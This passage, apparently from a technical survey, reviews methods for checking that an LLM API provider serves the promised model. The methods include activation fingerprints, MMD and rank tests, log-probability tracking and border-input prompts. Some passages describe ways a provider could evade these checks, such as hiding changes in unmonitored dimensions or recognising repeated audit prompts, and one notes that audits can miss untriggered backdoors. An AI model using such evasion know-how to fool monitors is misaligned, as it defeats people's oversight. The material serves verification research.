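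It may also be possible to remove the rounding noise that hides small edits. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reproduced activations exactly, even across several types of Nvidia GPU, by imitating each GPU's order of operations in software. This requires detailed information about how the provider ran the model, and it fails if the run included certain operations whose order varies unpredictably. Where it works, the provider can replace the projection with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of the activations does. Because the match must be exact, a dishonest provider also has no error tolerance to exploit.

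### Does the seed have to stay secret?

The seed can be public if the verifier only wants to find honest mistakes. With k = 32 and d = 4,096, the projection discards 4,064 dimensions, but a bug or quantization is extremely unlikely to change the activations only in those dimensions.

A dishonest provider that knew the seed could in principle train a modified model to hide its changes in the dimensions that the projection ignores. The model would have to hide them for every token in every context, and nobody has published a test of how hard that is. It may be easier for the provider to run the right model over a reply that the wrong model has already generated, and keeping the seed secret would not prevent this.

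The provider needs the seed to calculate the fingerprints, so the usual advice to keep it secret doesn't quite work here. The verifier can instead reveal the seed after the provider has committed to its activations.

1. The provider generates the reply, stores the full activations and publishes a hash of them.
2. The verifier reveals a new random seed.
3. The provider sends the projected activations.
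4. For a few randomly chosen tokens, the provider also sends the full activations. The verifier checks that they match both the hash and the projections.

*VeriLLM* (2025) uses the same order to choose which parts of the activations to check. It derives the random seed from the published hashes of all participants, so no participant can predict the seed when committing. *Training Witnesses* (2026), a protocol for verifying how a model was trained, includes secret material in the hashes and changes the key after every commitment.

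The drawback of providing the seed later is that the provider must store the activations until then, which takes about 8 kilobytes per token, or 8 megabytes for a reply of 1,000 tokens. If the provider knows the seed in advance, it can discard each activation as soon as it has projected it.

The verifier should also hide which requests it will check, because a provider could otherwise run the right model only for those. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider sends a commitment to its token scores with every reply. The auditor behaves like an ordinary user and reveals itself only after receiving a reply, when the provider can no longer change those scores. Caching the data needed for an audit takes about 1 kilobyte per token even for the largest open models, and the provider can delete it if nobody requests an audit within a set time.

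## Can a change in the model be detected from its outputs alone?

An outside user can often detect a change in a model from its outputs alone. If the provider shares log probabilities, ten one-token replies can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. With text alone, 15 one-token replies to carefully chosen prompts work almost as well. The main tests don't use random projections, and slicing would help with only a few kinds of change.

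### Why the prompts should stay fixed

New kinds of questions can set off the same alarm as a new model. The user can rule this out by sending the same prompts every time, so that a change in the replies must come from the provider. The cause may still be new hardware, a different sampling temperature or a new system prompt (hidden instructions placed before the user's text) rather than new weights.

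Fixed prompts also make the test more sensitive. Suppose 90% of the variance in the replies' embeddings comes from differences between prompts, and 10% from random variation between replies to the same prompt. Comparing replies prompt by prompt removes the 90%, so detecting a mean shift takes about a tenth as many replies. But a dishonest provider may recognise the repeated prompts and answer them with the right model.

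### Slicing embeddings and log probabilities

A sliced distance between old and new replies would work as follows.

1. The user collects r replies to each fixed prompt as a reference, and another r replies later.
2. An embedding model converts each reply into a vector.
3. The user calculates the sliced Wasserstein distance between the old and new replies to each prompt, then averages over the prompts.
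4. A permutation test shuffles replies between the two periods, but only within each prompt.

Ten replies per period are enough for step 4, since there are 184,756 ways to divide the 20 replies to even one prompt.

Step 2 is optional for vectors of log probabilities. The provider returns only the highest log probabilities, so a token's value may appear in some replies and not others. Chauvin and colleagues fill each gap with the lowest log probability in that reply, because the missing value can't be higher.

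Embeddings discard some evidence of a change. They may give almost the same vector to two wordings of the same answer, and compressing a model's weights may change little except the wording. Kornhardt and colleagues found another loss when they averaged each text's hidden states instead of using only the last one. Averaging helped MAUVE, a score for text generators, detect changes near the beginning of a text, but the score fell almost to zero when junk tokens made up 10% of the text, so it could not separate moderate from severe corruption.

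Their double-sliced distance, which uses every token's hidden state, was smallest at sampling temperatures of about 0.9 to 1.0 and rose at lower and higher temperatures, so it might detect when a provider changes the temperature. But they used 5,000 texts of up to 1,024 tokens from each source. At $12 per million output tokens, 5,000 such texts would cost up to about $61 per comparison. A permutation test might need fewer texts, because it only has to detect a difference, not measure it precisely.

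*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes the closest existing test. It compares samples of response embeddings using the energy distance, which is an exact average over all projection directions. With a few hundred replies, the energy distance is fast to compute, and sampling random directions instead would only add noise.

### Comparing text token by token

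*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies MMD directly to text. Its kernel counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. For example, "the cat sat down" and "the dog sat down" match in three positions.

The test used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with about ten replies of up to 50 tokens per prompt. At a 5% false positive rate, it had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking (altering word choices so that the text can later be identified). It had much less power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data were computer code and the test prompts were from Wikipedia.

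In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the published weights. They accepted either 16-bit or 32-bit weights as correct. Each audit cost less than $1. One provider's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

The test is closely related to random projections. Each reply can be represented as a vector with a coordinate for every possible token at every position, set to 1 if the token appears there and 0 otherwise. The kernel is the inner product of two such vectors, so MMD² is the squared distance between the two mean vectors. Comparing random projections of the means would only approximate this distance, up to a constant factor.

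The test compares only means, so it can't detect a change in how tokens combine. Suppose a model answers "red car" half the time and "blue bike" otherwise, and later switches to "red bike" and "blue car". Each token is as common in each position as before, so MMD is zero. A Wasserstein distance between slices would be positive along almost every direction. A kernel that counts shared sequences of tokens would also detect this change, but Gao and colleagues found such a kernel had less power in their experiments.

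### One reply per prompt

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) make the test harder for a provider to recognise by sending 100 prompts from real conversations, each only once.

1. For each prompt, the user gets one reply from the provider and generates 100 replies with a trusted copy of the model.
2. The trusted copy ranks all possible tokens at each position from most to least likely. A reply's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks.
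3. The user finds where the provider's score falls among the 100 trusted scores. If it exceeds 83 of them, its percentile is 0.83.
4. If the models are the same, the percentiles for the 100 prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A Cramér–von Mises test checks this.

Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that sends a fraction of requests to a different model. They measured each test's power, or how often it detected the substitution, as that fraction rose from 0 to 1, and then averaged the power over all fractions. A test that gave random results would average about 0.05, its false positive rate. The MMD test used ten prompts with ten replies each, for a total of 100 requests, the same number as the other test.

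| Substitute | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit weights | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit weights | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit weights | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit weights | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit weights | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit weights | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Neither test reliably detected 8-bit weights. The rank test was much better at detecting hidden system prompts designed to remove a model's safeguards, scoring at least 0.86.

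The rank test is also less sensitive to formatting than MMD. One provider omitted the space at the start of each reply, which moved every character by one position. MMD flagged this provider every time, but only 21% of the time after Zhu and colleagues restored the space.

The rank test reduces each reply to one number, as a projection does, but it uses the trusted model to determine that number. *You've Changed* (2025) does something similar without a trusted model, applying Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to individual features of the text.

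### Honest providers also differ

Providers that serve the right model may still use different temperatures, system prompts or penalties for repeating words. A test that accepts only one configuration can therefore wrongly flag an honest provider. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large MMD distances even between instances of the same model, including one from a reputable provider. It also found that the MMD test's power to detect quantization of a smaller model was always below 20%, whereas Gao and colleagues reported high power.

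*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) set detection thresholds to cover 16 to 18 legitimate configurations. With these thresholds, neither the MMD test nor the rank test ever detected a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with a closely related model.

Their own method relies on the fact that a different setting shifts all the replies, while a substitute model adds a few odd ones.

1. A trusted copy measures how much more surprising each reply is than a typical one, in standard deviations.
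2. The method chooses the temperature at which these scores add up to approximately zero, which removes most of the shared shift.
3. It counts the replies that still score above 3. An alarm requires more of these than any legitimate configuration would usually produce.

The method's false positive rate was at most 6.9% across 26 honest endpoints. With 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. When the replies were long, it almost never detected an older version of the Qwen model served by its own developer.

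Like MMD, a sliced distance would be affected by a change in temperature, because temperature changes the whole distribution of replies. It would work better for comparing a provider with its own past than for comparing different providers, since a provider's settings should usually stay the same over time.

### Tracking log probabilities

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and request one token. Rounding makes the log probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so they average each token's log probability over ten replies from each of the two periods being compared. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages, and a permutation test sets the threshold.

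The log-probability test had an overall AUC of 0.915 on 290 altered versions of five open models, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' MMD test and 0.878 for a test based on 100 algebra questions. The changes included fine-tuning, removing weights and adding noise to them. The log-probability test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices. For one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did.

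Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They compared the latest 24 replies with the previous 24 and flagged a change only if the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. This strict rule makes the live monitor less sensitive than the benchmark results suggest. The monitor flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. No provider confirmed what had happened, so the false positive rate is unknown.

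With log probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the user could also learn what kind of change occurred. The model's final matrix limits its token scores to a subspace with no more dimensions than the final activation. According to *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), a change in the scores but not in this subspace suggests a new hidden prompt or a partial update. A change in the subspace suggests full fine-tuning, or a LoRA update if the change has low rank.

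### Prompts on the border between two tokens

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, also by Chauvin and colleagues, achieves similar sensitivity without log probabilities. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely first token. For two tokens whose scores differ by g, the probability of choosing the first at temperature T is

1/(1 + exp(−g/T)).

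If two tokens have equal scores, the score difference g is 0 and each token has a probability of 0.5. Suppose a small update raises g to 0.01. At temperature T = 1, the probability of the higher-scoring token rises only to 0.5025, and detecting that change would take more than 300,000 replies. At T = 0.001, it rises to 0.99995, so the other token is almost never sampled. If the scores had already differed by 1 before the update, the same token would be sampled almost every time at T = 0.001, both before and after the update.

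Rounding and variation between runs make exact ties between the top two tokens fairly common, though in theory they should almost never happen. To find them, the user sends short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one first token, called border inputs. The user then records 50 reference replies to each of five border inputs. To check for changes later, the user collects three new replies to each. If the model hasn't changed and both tokens are equally likely, the three replies to a given prompt will all be the same 25% of the time, but this will happen for all five prompts only about 0.1% of the time.

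On an expanded set of altered models, this method had an AUC of 0.90 overall and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, when the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

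### How much change is acceptable?

A statistically significant change may be too small to matter. One step of fine-tuning on an ordinary conversation is detectable but unlikely to make a model's answers noticeably worse. When Gao and colleagues compared providers on coding tasks, MMD explained only 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. An alarm also needn't mean that anyone substituted a different model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which the provider considers the model unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change because it can affect reproducibility. That standard suits a researcher repeating an experiment, but it is too strict for someone who only wants to know whether the model has become more toxic.

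*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test in which the user sets a tolerance ε. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and places imaginary bets that the model has changed.

1. It sends the same prompt to the trusted model and the current one.
2. A scoring function gives each reply a number between 0 and 1, such as its toxicity. Call the scores b and b′.
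3. A small neural network φ, trained on earlier scores, tries to give higher outputs for the trusted model than for the current one.
4. The test multiplies its wealth by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/exp(ε).
5. It raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 20. Otherwise, it retrains φ on the new scores and continues.

The distance between the models is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed network can achieve. If this distance is at most ε, each bet multiplies the wealth by at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε) on average, which never exceeds 1. The wealth then has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20. The false positive rate therefore stays at or below 5% however often the user checks, whereas repeating an ordinary test would raise it.

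For example, if the bets increase the wealth by a typical 2% per prompt when ε = 0, the test raises an alarm after about 151 prompts. With the same bets and ε = 0.0038, it takes about 187 prompts. If ε is above 0.0198, the wealth tends to shrink, so the test will probably never raise an alarm.

Richter and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance ε by measuring a change that the user would accept. They measured a distance of 0.0038 between Llama 3 8B and the same model with different sampling settings. With ε set to this value, the test consistently detected increased toxicity in five versions of the model fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. At much higher tolerances, it did not detect the increases.

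With zero tolerance, the test detected the least altered of ten deliberately corrupted versions of Llama almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. In a translation experiment, it distinguished Llama from a specialised multilingual model that translated better after about 100 prompts. The test requires a reliable scoring function, and it can miss a backdoor that ordinary prompts don't trigger.

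A sliced distance could also have a tolerance ε, below which changes are ignored. A permutation test can't include this tolerance, because shuffling the samples simulates only the case where the true distance is zero. The user could instead calculate a bootstrap confidence interval for the distance and raise an alarm only if the whole interval lies above ε.

### Which test to use, and when slicing could help

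The table compares the five main tests. Costs are for one check at the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues use, $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. The last column gives the smallest change detected in each study, but the studies used different models and training settings.

| Test | What the user needs | Replies per check | Cost per check | Smallest change detected |
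|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD on text | Text, and published weights or earlier replies | 250 of up to 50 tokens | About $0.16 | 42 steps of fine-tuning |
| Rank test | Text and the model's weights | 100 of up to 30 tokens | About $0.04, plus prompts | One pass of fine-tuning on 500 examples |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 10 of one token | About $0.0002 | One step of fine-tuning |
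| Border inputs | Text at temperature 0 | 15 of one token | About $0.0003 | One step of fine-tuning |
| Behavioural audit | Text, a trusted model and a scoring function | About 100 to 2,000 | Depends on length | A small rise in toxicity |

The published yearly costs overstate the difference between the two cheapest tests because they cover different amounts of testing. Border inputs cost $2.20 a year with a complete check every hour, while the $0.14 for log-probability tracking covers only one request an hour. A complete log-probability check every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

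None of the papers that introduced these tests compared them with a random projection statistic, so any advantage of slicing has to be inferred from the tests' designs. Slicing would not improve the rank test or the audit, because both already reduce each reply to one number. It is also unnecessary for border inputs, where the user only has to count a few different tokens.

Slicing could help log-probability tracking, which compares only averages. If a provider starts splitting traffic between two versions of a model, a token's log probability might alternate between −1 and −2 instead of staying near −1.5. The average would stay the same, but the Wasserstein distance from the original distribution would increase. With 20 log probabilities, a random direction typically keeps 22% of a shift in one of them, compared with 1.6% for an activation with 4,096 coordinates. Comparing each token's full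 distribution separately would also detect this change. Random directions are more useful when the relationship between tokens changes but each token's own distribution stays the same.

Embeddings suit long replies better than a position-by-position comparison, which one extra word can disrupt, but the change still has to be fairly large. If an embedding has 768 independent coordinates with equal variance, a test that averages over all directions can reliably detect a mean shift of about 0.9 standard deviations with 250 replies per period. A new system prompt might cause a shift of that size, but 8-bit quantization probably wouldn't.
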